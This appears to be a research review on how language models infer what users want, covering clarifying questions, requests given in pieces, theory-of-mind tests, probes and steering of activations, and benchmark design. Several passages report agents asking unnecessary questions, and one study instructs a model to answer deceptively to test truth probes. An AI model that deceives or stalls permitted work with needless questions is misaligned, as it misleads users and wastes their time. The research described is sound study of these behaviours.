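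To estimate what a model knows, Tang, Tomov and colleagues have it list possible answers and write a more specific question for each, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" The model then answers each specific question several times, and the method keeps only the answers the model reliably repeats. They compared the resulting lists with the correct answers each model knew, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and false entries. On 100 carefully checked questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59 when it listed its answers once and 74 with the follow-up questions. The stronger GPT-5.5 improved only from 68 to 69.

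The rule makes the best use of what a model knows, but the model may not know enough to give the user the right answer. A model that knows only the 2016 film will say "Scarlett Johansson" to someone who has just watched the 1967 one. It can be very sure and still wrong, like the observer who never considered the dentist. Tang, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also doesn't cover the case where a model knows that there are two films but not who voiced the snake in one of them. That model could still usefully ask which film the user means, or say which film its answer refers to.

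### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often supply the missing details later, whether or not the model asks for them. Someone might ask for a 35-minute playlist, then for Taylor Swift songs, then add Maroon 5, and only then say that Taylor Swift should get 20 minutes. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete requests into pieces like these and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task. The strongest models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

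When models got a request in pieces over several turns, they scored 39% lower on average than when they got it all at once. They kept 95% of their original performance when the pieces came as a list in a single message, so splitting the request had not lost much information. The scoring favoured the longer conversations, because a model could answer after every turn and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt.

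Researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. The models' scores in their best runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they frequently went wrong, typically by answering before they had enough information, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on their own faulty answer when the user supplied the real details.

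An early wrong guess can therefore lead to more than one bad reply, which strengthens the case for asking, or at least for waiting. But telling the models in advance that the request would probably be incomplete raised performance by only about 1%. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Laban and colleagues advise users to put everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation with it.

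Users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user adds a detail, corrects one, or moves to a related task, for example from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The final request was always equivalent to an ordinary test question, so they could score the last answer automatically. These are GPT-5.5's results on primary-school maths problems:

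| What happens in the conversation | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| The user states everything at once | 99.0% |
| The user adds details twice | 96.0% |
| The user corrects details twice | 97.0% |
| The user switches task twice | 87.5% |
| All of these, six changes in total | 80.5% |

Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96% of the time after additions and corrections, but only 82% of the time after two switches. In a test with database queries, GPT-5.5 scored 80% when it received the complete request in a single message and 65% after switches. Restating the current request at every turn raised the score after switches to 75%, so losing track of the request seems to explain about two thirds of the 15-point loss. The rest occurred even though the model had been given the correct request.

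Even an idea that the user rejects can do harm. In an example from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the price of four bags and then says they might buy two. Chen and colleagues made four versions of 414 conversations and averaged the results of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

| What the user does after asking about four bags | Bags wanted | Correct final answers |
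|---|---|---|
| Continues with the other details | 4 | 55.4% |
| Asks two questions about the number, without changing it | 4 | 51.0% |
| Suggests two bags, then rejects the idea | 4 | 47.4% |
| Suggests two bags, then accepts the idea | 2 | 49.9% |

The errors that appeared only after a rejected suggestion often contained the rejected content. The number two had become a surface cue. Users usually mention a number because they want the model to use it, but here it was no longer relevant to what they wanted. Even when the whole exchange was in one message, a rejected suggestion lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

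The drop from 91.7% when a request is complete to 55.4% when it arrives in pieces is harder to interpret. Five of the eight models scored 42–43% on the database tasks despite differing greatly in strength, which suggests that the way the test splits up those tasks limits every model. On programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%. GPT-5.5's small losses in Tack and colleagues' test also suggest that recent models can handle a few details given late, at least on easy problems.

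### Context instead of a question

Two people who share a task can leave a lot unsaid. If a colleague standing at a locked cupboard with full hands says "Can you get that?", you don't need to ask what "that" is. In the example of the two Annas, an assistant that sees a meeting with the client about the draft on this afternoon's calendar may become sure enough to send the draft without asking.

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this with a game much like the keys-and-gems game used with LIRAS. A simulated partner wants one of several gems, walks part of the way to it and gives the helper an instruction. In one scenario, the partner stops beside a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" A yellow door also blocks the way to the gem, so a good helper brings both keys. Of the 20 instructions, eight were clear, six left out something necessary and six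 had more than one possible meaning. The helper had to infer which gem the partner wanted and write a plan without asking questions.

Saad and colleagues gave 52 students a description of the game with two worked problems, and gave the models nearly the same description. In another version, the models saw seven worked examples with reasoning and extra rules, including one telling them to infer which gem the partner wanted.

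| Helper | Inferred the right goal | Gave a correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, description only | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, description only | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, worked examples | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, description only | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, worked examples | 30% | 30% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 perform comparably to people when given the worked examples. But the students had no such examples, so it is fairer to compare them with the models given only the description. Both models did worse in that comparison, though DeepSeek-R1's shortfall was not quite statistically significant. Their typical mistake was to take the words too literally. When asked to unlock a red door, the models unlocked it and ignored the blue door that also stood between the partner and the gem. GPT-4o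 improved from 10 correct scenarios to 17 with the examples, which shows that it could use the partner's movements and the layout once it had seen how.

The students found some scenarios hard too. When the partner said "Can you go get the red key?" while walking towards a blue one, only 56% understood the plan. If the share of students who were right is a fair estimate of how sure a helper could be, guessing would be better than asking in only four of the 20 scenarios, assuming the same trade-off between asking and guessing wrong as in the example with the two Annas.

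The models also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. GPT-4o with the description alone labelled all 20 unclear, including the eight clear ones. With the worked examples, it still labelled 17 unclear. Several of Su and Cardie's models also labelled almost everything ambiguous. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it labelled an instruction unclear, it would have asked many unnecessary questions.

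### How often coding agents ask

Context cannot supply a fact that only the client knows. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps in such cases. They based 100 software projects on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions, but then had to build the software without further help. A project counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

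GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 6% of the projects without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Of the nine models that asked questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%.

These large gains probably exceed what an agent would get from questioning a typical client. The tests depended on details such as how to start the program and how to format its output. A real client might accept any reasonable choice, but here an agent whose choice didn't match the tests failed the whole project. The agents were also instructed to ask about such details, so the results measure how well they used the opportunity, not whether they would have asked unprompted.

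Asking questions also didn't recover everything. GPT-5.6 Luna closed 62% of the gap between having no answers and having the complete requirements. Part of the remaining gap comes from questions it never asked, and some comes from misunderstanding. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models later described it wrongly in 3–6% of cases.

Some evidence also comes from everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of its turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic's blog post about the study.

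This is much more often than the models in Su and Cardie's study asked, but the situations differ. A programmer is there to reply, a wrong guess can waste an hour's work, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude also stopped for reasons other than unclear intent. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Others were to request test results, passwords or permission.

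A rising rate of questions suggests that Claude has some sense of when it is unsure. But Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first.

### Reasons not to ask more

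When models ask too rarely, making them ask more has drawbacks that tests of clarification often leave out. The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* answers at once and never loses patience. A real client may not reply until the next morning, so an agent that stops for a trivial question can lose a night's work. Yang and colleagues point out that unnecessary questions also interrupt the user and make the conversation worse.

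Models sometimes ask questions they could answer themselves. *CONTRA* (2026) describes coding agents that ask about things the requirements or the earlier conversation already settle, or about things unrelated to the task. Models left to decide when to ask also often miss necessary questions. Since the same agent can make both mistakes, asking more questions overall would not fix the problem. Reading the project's files first is usually easier on the user than asking, since the user only has to wait briefly.

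Users can't answer every question. A person who reports that a program crashes may have no opinion on which of two internal functions should handle the error. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, success often levelled off or declined as the number of questions rose. A model trained to prefer relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37%, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

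A question may also make the model's own task harder. In the test with the bags, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points when the user asked two questions about a number that stayed the same. Those questions added no information, so the result doesn't show that a useful question from the model would do more harm than good. But it suggests that lengthening a conversation can lower accuracy as well as take up the user's time. The effect varied a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% on programming tasks, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 93% to 92%.

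### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their models should read a request. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document that describes how Claude should think and behave, tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading and to take requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, and someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its argument rewritten.

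Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request and the standards a user wouldn't think to mention. A user who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. The user presumably also wants the program to stay in the same programming language. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, however, it should try to avoid losing time while it waits for a reply, for instance by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse, and keep working in the meantime.

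OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, likewise tells them to consider the intent behind the wording. Its advice on when to ask questions closely resembles the calculation about the two Annas. The model should weigh the downsides of asking against those of a wrong assumption and consider how uncertain it is. If a mistake would do little harm, the model should usually make a reasonable assumption and, where appropriate, state it. The user can then correct a wrong guess more easily, so the model needs less confidence to go ahead.

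Clarifying questions work for users who want the model to understand them, but they are of little use when the user has a reason to lie. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework mixture could be preparing a display or building a bomb, and would claim to be preparing a display either way. Models trained only to comply or refuse have to decide largely by how innocent the request sounds, which a malicious user can control.

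*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes a different approach, used for GPT-5. During training, OpenAI assessed the safety of the model's answers instead of trying to classify the user's intent. The model should give the most helpful answer it can without details that someone could use to cause serious harm. OpenAI reported that, on questions that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, this made answers safer than those of o3, which had learnt to either comply or refuse. It also reported that the model was more helpful overall. The model still has to work out what the user is asking for, but it relies less on guessing why. In the firework case, it can explain general precautions and refer the user to the manufacturer's instructions, where an honest technician would have to look up the exact figure.

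## Intent that a model represents but does not act on

Telling a model to consider the purpose behind a request only helps if the model acts on the purpose it identifies. It may not, just as most models that recognised ambiguous questions answered them without asking what the user meant. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this failure in an everyday exchange in which someone shows a chatbot a birdhouse they have just finished and says they are proud of it. They want recognition, but the chatbot often offers feedback. The reply doesn't show whether the chatbot misjudged what they wanted or identified it and offered feedback anyway, so Kwon looked inside the model.

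### Decoding an intent from activations

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these numbers to see whether they contain a given piece of information. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

Kwon's probe had to tell whether the user wanted recognition or evaluation, using the activations h from just before the model starts its reply:

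P(recognition) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that the probabilities fit the labelled examples. As a simplified example, suppose h contains only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. A message with activations (1, 3) then gets a score of 2 − 3 = −1, which gives a 27% probability of recognition, so the probe classifies the message as "evaluation".

The training messages covered 60 objects, with two messages about each. Both ended in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and differed only in the opening. In one the sender was proud of the object, and in the other the sender asked for blunt criticism. Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening.

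A probe could succeed on such messages just by detecting words like "proud" and "flaws". Kwon therefore trained it on seven versions of the openings and tested it on the eighth, whose wording was not in the training data. A classifier that only counted words scored 48% on this test, which is no better than guessing. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, the probe scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24 of 36. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored no higher than 61% at the layers Kwon reports.

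The requests for criticism also contained an instruction ("be blunt"), while the proud openings didn't, so the probe might have detected whether a message contained an instruction. When Kwon added an instruction to the proud openings too, asking the model just to celebrate, the probe still scored at least 95% at its best layer on each of four models, while word counting scored 69%.

These controls show that the probe doesn't depend on particular words. But the sender in these messages says what they want, so the model only has to understand it in new wording. In a harder version, the sender mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want recognition, or that it is going in a portfolio, which suggests they want criticism. The probe scored 87–95% on six models, compared with 65% for word counting.

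This evidence for inferred intent is less secure, because birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios and a probe could respond to warmth rather than intent. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama 3.1 8B. The labels are also debatable, since someone might show a present to fix its flaws before the birthday.

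### Same information, different replies

When the sender stated the intent, the probe reached 100% on all six models. The models' replies to people who wanted recognition varied much more. Phi-3.5-mini left out unwanted feedback 93% of the time, Mistral 7B 88% and Qwen2.5-14B 82%. Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did so only 57–65% of the time, and Kwon classes these three as failing to act on the intent by default.

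Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Mistral 7B did slightly better than a model twice as large. The models also learn to distinguish the two intents before they are trained to follow instructions. On the untuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 99%. Kwon suggests that the models may differ in how readily they offer feedback.

Kwon used a list of typical phrases to identify feedback. The list's classifications matched the majority of three human raters on 88% of 60 replies. The replies were limited to 40 tokens, about two sentences. Replies of normal length leave more room for unwanted advice, so the percentages could be lower in ordinary use.

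### Changing the activations

A probe shows that information is present, but not whether it can affect the reply. Kwon tested this by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes, and used the probe's weights, w, as the direction. In the small example, adding half of w turns (1, 3) into (2, 2.5) and raises the probe's probability of recognition from 27% to 82%. Steering with the probe's own weights necessarily changes the probe's output, but it may not change the model's reply.

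It did change. On Qwen2.5-3B, the share of replies without unwanted feedback rose from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. But steering towards recognition also affected people who had asked for criticism:

| Model | Feedback to people who wanted recognition | Feedback to people who asked for it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% → 2% | 77% → 7% | 42 → 5 |
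| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% → 5% | 80% → 12% | 40 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 15% | 68% → 42% | 25 → 27 |

Like selectivity in the car wash pairs, the last column measures how much the model's behaviour depends on what the person wants. By default, even the three "failing" models offered feedback much more often to people who asked for it. In the two Qwen models, steering improved replies to proud makers but almost removed this difference, so the models became less responsive to intent.

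Kwon argues that the steering makes the model treat everyone as wanting recognition, and that this overrides the explicit request. The table fits that explanation, but it would also fit a direction that merely suppresses feedback. Kwon's evidence against the second possibility is that a separate direction for offering feedback, estimated from the replies alone, was nearly perpendicular to the steering direction. This evidence is only moderate, because the estimate was noisy, as Kwon acknowledges, and two quite different directions can both reduce feedback.

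To compare the probe's direction with random ones, Kwon steered replies to 24 messages both towards evaluation and towards recognition, and counted how many more contained feedback when steered towards evaluation. The difference was 14 replies on Qwen2.5-3B and 16 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 13 and 15 for the most effective of 48 random directions of the same length. With longer replies of 100 tokens, the difference on Qwen2.5-3B was only 4 for the probe's direction, while random directions reached 12. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's direction tied with the best random direction in short replies but led by 7 to 3 in longer ones.

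The comparison of default replies across six models and the successful tests against random directions all come from the contrast between recognition and evaluation. Kwon tried two other contrasts:

- *Venting or solving a problem.* Steering raised the share of replies that respected a wish to vent from 70% to 98% on Qwen2.5-3B. Llama 3.1 8B already managed 88%. However, word counting could identify the intent 79% of the time.
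- *Support or help with a difficulty.* The probe decoded this unstated intent at 71–86%, compared with 57% for word counting. But the replies depended on it only weakly, and steering did no better than random directions.

There is evidence that models represent several kinds of sender intent, but almost all the evidence that a specific direction controls how they respond to that intent concerns only one kind.

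### Knowing what a character knows

The story about Mary and the mouldy crisps shows a similar gap without probes. In *SimpleToM*, even GPT-5 was much better at saying what a character knew than at predicting what the character would do. Gu and colleagues built the test around ten situations where people commonly lack information, such as buying sealed food or second-hand goods. On 50 of the stories, people's accuracy was fairly similar across the questions about knowledge, behaviour and judgement.

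The models were worse at predicting a character's behaviour than at identifying what the character knew, but the gap varied with the situation. It was small in stories about healthcare products. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more careful with such topics.

Specific instructions helped much more than vague ones. Telling GPT-4o to consider everyone's mental state changed its accuracy on behaviour from 49.5% to 47.3%. Telling it to reason step by step about what each person was or wasn't aware of raised that accuracy to 87.4%, and raised its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 15.3% to 86.7%. Kwon found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-3B. Stating explicitly what the sender wanted raised the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65% to 93%, but a vague reminder to consider what the sender was looking for lowered it to 45%. Kwon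 attributes the drop to the model treating the reminder as permission to help.

*SimpleToM* provides weaker evidence than Kwon's probe that a model has the relevant information, because its main character is always unaware and the correct answer to the knowledge question is therefore always "no". A tendency to answer "no" may explain why Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on that question while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. Kwon's probe had to distinguish two intents, so it would have scored only 50% by always giving the same answer.

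*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) repeated the test on three open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B was right about knowledge 99.4% of the time and about behaviour 28.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers run the test. Reminding the model what the character knew raised accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%.

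Solved examples had a less consistent effect. Adding one from the same type of situation to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had simply led the model to use what it knew about the character, both should have improved. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B judged behaviour correctly only 3.1% of the time, far below chance, presumably because it judged the character by facts that only the reader knew. Examples from other types of situation raised its accuracy to 42.2%.

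The strongest of these models is GPT-5, from 2025. Newer models have become more consistent on another theory-of-mind test, which counts a scenario as solved only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. According to the LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, and people scored 87.5. Unlike *SimpleToM*, this test doesn't separate knowledge from behaviour, so it can't show how much of the gap between them remains.

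### What a wrong answer can mean

A model that critiques the birdhouse may still have recognized the sender's intent, and a model that expects Mary to report the mould may still be able to say that she doesn't know about it. The difference matters little to the person who receives unwanted criticism, but it affects how to fix the problem. If the model lacks information about the intent, it needs more context or an answer to a clarifying question. If it has the information but tends to offer feedback anyway, a question will only annoy the user, and an explicit instruction about how to respond may be enough.

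Testing whether help works isn't enough to identify why a model failed. Saxena and colleagues point out that a model may improve because the help supplied knowledge it lacked. If the model doesn't improve, it may have needed a different kind of help. Researchers get better evidence by also asking about the intent separately or decoding it from the activations, provided they can show that what they decode is relevant to the reply.

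### Is the decoded information used?

A probe may decode information that plays no part in a model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing as an example. In a vision model that counted objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found information in the last layer that was easy to decode but had no influence on the answer. It also found the reverse in the middle layers, where activations influenced the answer but a probe could decode the count from them only poorly.

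One way to check whether a model uses information it represents is to remove that information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who located a direction with a probe, deleted it and measured how much the model's performance changed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a truth probe detected with what affected the model's answers. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split its activations into thousands of features. They then ranked the features twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

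Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A probe's direction can therefore combine a few features the model relies on with many that hardly affect its answer.

Kwon's steering adds information instead of removing it. It shows that the direction can affect the reply, at least for the contrast between recognition and evaluation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was just as large when Kwon ignored the first sentence of each reply, so steering didn't just insert an opening like "Congratulations". But the test doesn't show that the model relies on this direction without steering.

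One reason for doubt is that the vector Kwon added, at full strength, was as long as the average activation at that layer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the change that a different prompt produces. In a translation task and a verb-tense task, the vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as that change, and steering by the same amount as the prompt did had little effect. A large steering vector can evidently produce the right answer without recreating the state from which the model normally produces it.

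Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained models to track a state through a sequence of moves, then changed the activations that represented the current state. The models usually applied the next move to the altered state, and their answers changed appropriately when the next move was different. A comparable test for intent would change the activations so that they represent "recognition" instead of "evaluation", then check several consequences. The model should offer less feedback, and it should also give a different answer when asked what the sender wants.

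On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering had almost no effect there and worked from layer 28 onwards. Kwon takes this as a sign that the model represents the intent before it uses it, but acknowledges that the same delay is common for information that models do act on.

When a model reasons before answering, its written reasoning may affect its actions more than any single direction in its activations does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B fetch a key and open a door in a small grid world. Before the model began to reason, their probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key. Editing the activations during its reasoning gave them little control over its next move, but inserting reasoning from a different decision usually redirected it. In three failures they examined, the model correctly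 reported that a wall was in the way but still walked into it.

In their default replies, Kwon's models offered feedback about twice as often to people who wanted it as to those who didn't, so some information about the intent affects what the models write. It is uncertain whether that information acts through the direction the probe found. If it does, removing that direction should make the models treat proud makers and people who ask for criticism more alike.

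## How to build a test that surface cues cannot pass

Outsiders can't read or edit the activations of the strongest commercial models, so most of what they know about these models comes from test answers. Surface cues can make a model's reasoning look better than it is. For example, a model that always says "drive" passes the original car wash question. Badly chosen test items can also make the reasoning look worse than it is.

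### A hard set that may be hard for the wrong reason

*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) turns 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about what a speaker or writer intends. The datasets cover subjects including flight bookings, hate speech and scientists' reasons for citing each other. On the full set of 12,909 questions, the best of 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.7%. On a "Gem Set" of 470 hard questions, 17 of the 20 scored below 15.2%, the calculated score for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 16.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 11.7%.

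The hard questions were selected because all 11 open-weight models in the study had failed them on their first attempt. Those models, 11 of the 17, were therefore almost bound to score below random guessing. The other six were not used to select the questions, so their low scores are more informative. A model can do reliably worse than random guessing only if a particular wrong option is attractive. A misleading surface cue would have this effect, but so would a wrong answer key, because models that understand the question would all choose the same sensible answer and be marked wrong.

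A small share of bad labels can become a large share of a hard set. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, and that every open model fails 10% of the sound questions and 90% of the mislabelled ones. The hard set then contains 95 sound questions and 45 mislabelled ones, which raises the share of bad labels from 5% to 32%. Debatable labels become overrepresented in the same way. In one customer-support dataset, annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.75 out of 1, and 50 of the dataset's 152 questions in the full set ended up in the hard set.

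Yin and colleagues estimated human performance at 81.1% without giving anyone the test. They based the estimate on human scores and annotator agreement rates from the source datasets, but 29 of the 49 had neither. For a dataset that a single expert had labelled, they entered 100%. The same method gives 83.3% for the hard set, which would make the hard questions slightly easier for people than the full set. The method doesn't account for how the hard questions were chosen, so people's real score on them could be much lower.

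Training on 262,759 similar questions raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 38.1% to 70.5% on the full set and from 3.6% to 32.5% on the hard set, above every commercial model. The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the model could have learnt how each group of annotators used its labels. Yin and colleagues checked this by leaving one subject area at a time out of the training. On the full set, the average gain per area fell from about 26 points with complete training to about 6 when that area was left out. For empathetic replies, it fell from 50 points to 1. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the model got better at inferring unfamiliar intents, though a company that sorts customers' requests may still want a model that has learnt the company's labels.

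The gains on the hard set mean even less. Qwen3-4B was one of the models whose failures defined that set, so almost any change in its answers would raise its score, even a switch to random guessing. When the tested area was left out of training, the model's average score rose to about 12%, still below random guessing.

### Splitting the variation in the answers

One way around a doubtful answer key is to do without one. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, ask instead why a model's answers vary. If the model understands what users want, its answers should change when the intent changes and stay the same when only the wording does. For numerical answers v, scaled so that their total variance is 1, they divide the variance into three shares:

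- *Intent*: Var(E[v | intent]), how much the average answer differs between intents.
- *Phrasing*: E[Var(E[v | prompt])], how much the average answer differs between wordings of the same intent.
- *Remainder*: E[Var(v | prompt)], how much the answers differ when the model gets exactly the same prompt again.

Suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The prompt explains 0.6 of the variance, and intent accounts for 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, of that. Kunievsky and Evans's index is the harmonic mean of this figure and the intent share:

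index = 2 × 0.833 × 0.5 / (0.833 + 0.5) = 0.625

The formula simplifies to 2 × intent / (1 + intent + phrasing). With an intent share of 0.5, the index is 0.67 if the rest of the variance is random and 0.5 if the rest comes from phrasing. These two models are very different for a user, but their scores differ by only 0.17, so it helps to report the three shares as well.

Kunievsky and Evans used 24 estimation questions, each with 12 intents and 10 wordings. They produced the wordings by translating the questions through a chain of languages and back into English. Intent explained about 20% of the variance in two small Llama models' answers, compared with about 50% for a larger Llama model and two Gemma models. The method also reveals failures that a single wording would hide. When asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events, Gemma 3 27B answered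 around 40 for some wordings and often more than 100 for others. Wording explained 69% of the variance on that task and intent only 16%.

But a model can be consistent and wrong. Kunievsky and Evans describe a model trained only on 2020 economic data that answers questions about 2023 with the same outdated figures however the user words them. They accept this because they want to measure comprehension separately from correctness. A worse case is a model that always recommends walking when the user needs the car at the car wash and driving when the user only wants a gift card. All the variation in its answers comes from intent, so the same calculation gives it a perfect index of 1, while its selectivity is −1. The method also can't assess a model that answers "walk" every time, since there is no variance to divide.

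The method's definition of intent is also unusual. Two prompts share an intent if they call for the same distribution of answers, so asking whether a coin lands heads and asking whether a random number is positive count as the same intent if the answers are coded alike. In the experiments, changing a value in a template, such as the income in a question about tax, counts as a new intent, although most people would say the user still wants to know the tax. This means a model that merely reacts to the number gets credit for understanding. The method is therefore most useful alongside an answer key, where it can show whether errors come with particular wordings or occur at random.

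### Losing track of the scene

A model can also fail a question about intent because it fails to track where things are. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters by having a program do the tracking. A language model first translates a story into starting facts and a list of actions such as "move", "open" and "tell". The program carries out each action if its preconditions hold and ignores it otherwise. The language model then gets the resulting sequence of states and answers the question.

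| GPT-4o's method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Translated actions, no program | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Translated actions and program | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| *People* | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

MMToM-QA is about people searching a flat, MuMA-ToM involves several people, and FanToM uses conversations that people join and leave. On MMToM-QA's questions about goals, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mostly for unreliable reading and record-keeping. They tested only these three and left out several older benchmarks that models already nearly solve, so the finding may not apply to theory-of-mind tests in general.

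It is also debatable how much of the task the program leaves to the model. Its records include which objects each person has seen and which remarks each has heard. In FanToM, working out who heard what is most of the problem, so the program does part of the reasoning about minds. The result for goals is more convincing, because a list of what someone saw doesn't include what they wanted.

Some failures remained even with correct records. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 wrong answers and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees a packet of chips and leaves it there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips, although someone who wanted them would probably have taken them. The chips were a surface cue because she had just looked at them. Yi and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers run the same check and treat the questions models still fail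 as better candidates for testing beliefs and intentions.

### Acting on what others know

Most of these tests consist of questions about a finished story. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) instead asks models to make a character believe something. For example, the model must get Olivia to the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The characters go where the model sends them and know only what they have seen. One solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

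In 440 tasks, someone had to end up with a false belief. For each task, the models also answered questions about a finished story, and passed only if they answered them all correctly.

| | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| *People* | – | 54.8% |

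The two tests rank the four models in opposite orders, though the two Claude models differ by only one task on the questions. GPT-5 also acted successfully in 74 of the 102 tasks where it got a question wrong. A question-and-answer test would therefore have been a poor guide to which model could use what it knew about the characters.

GPT-5's lead over people is large, but the comparison has limits. The 40 participants were paid volunteers who did 15 tasks each, with one attempt at each. They moved icons on a screen, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a pilot with a text version. Slater and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't pass two practice tasks, which probably raised the human average. Some of the remaining errors may come from fatigue or tracking several goals at once. On the 160 tasks that required only true beliefs, people succeeded 89% of the time and GPT-5 88%.

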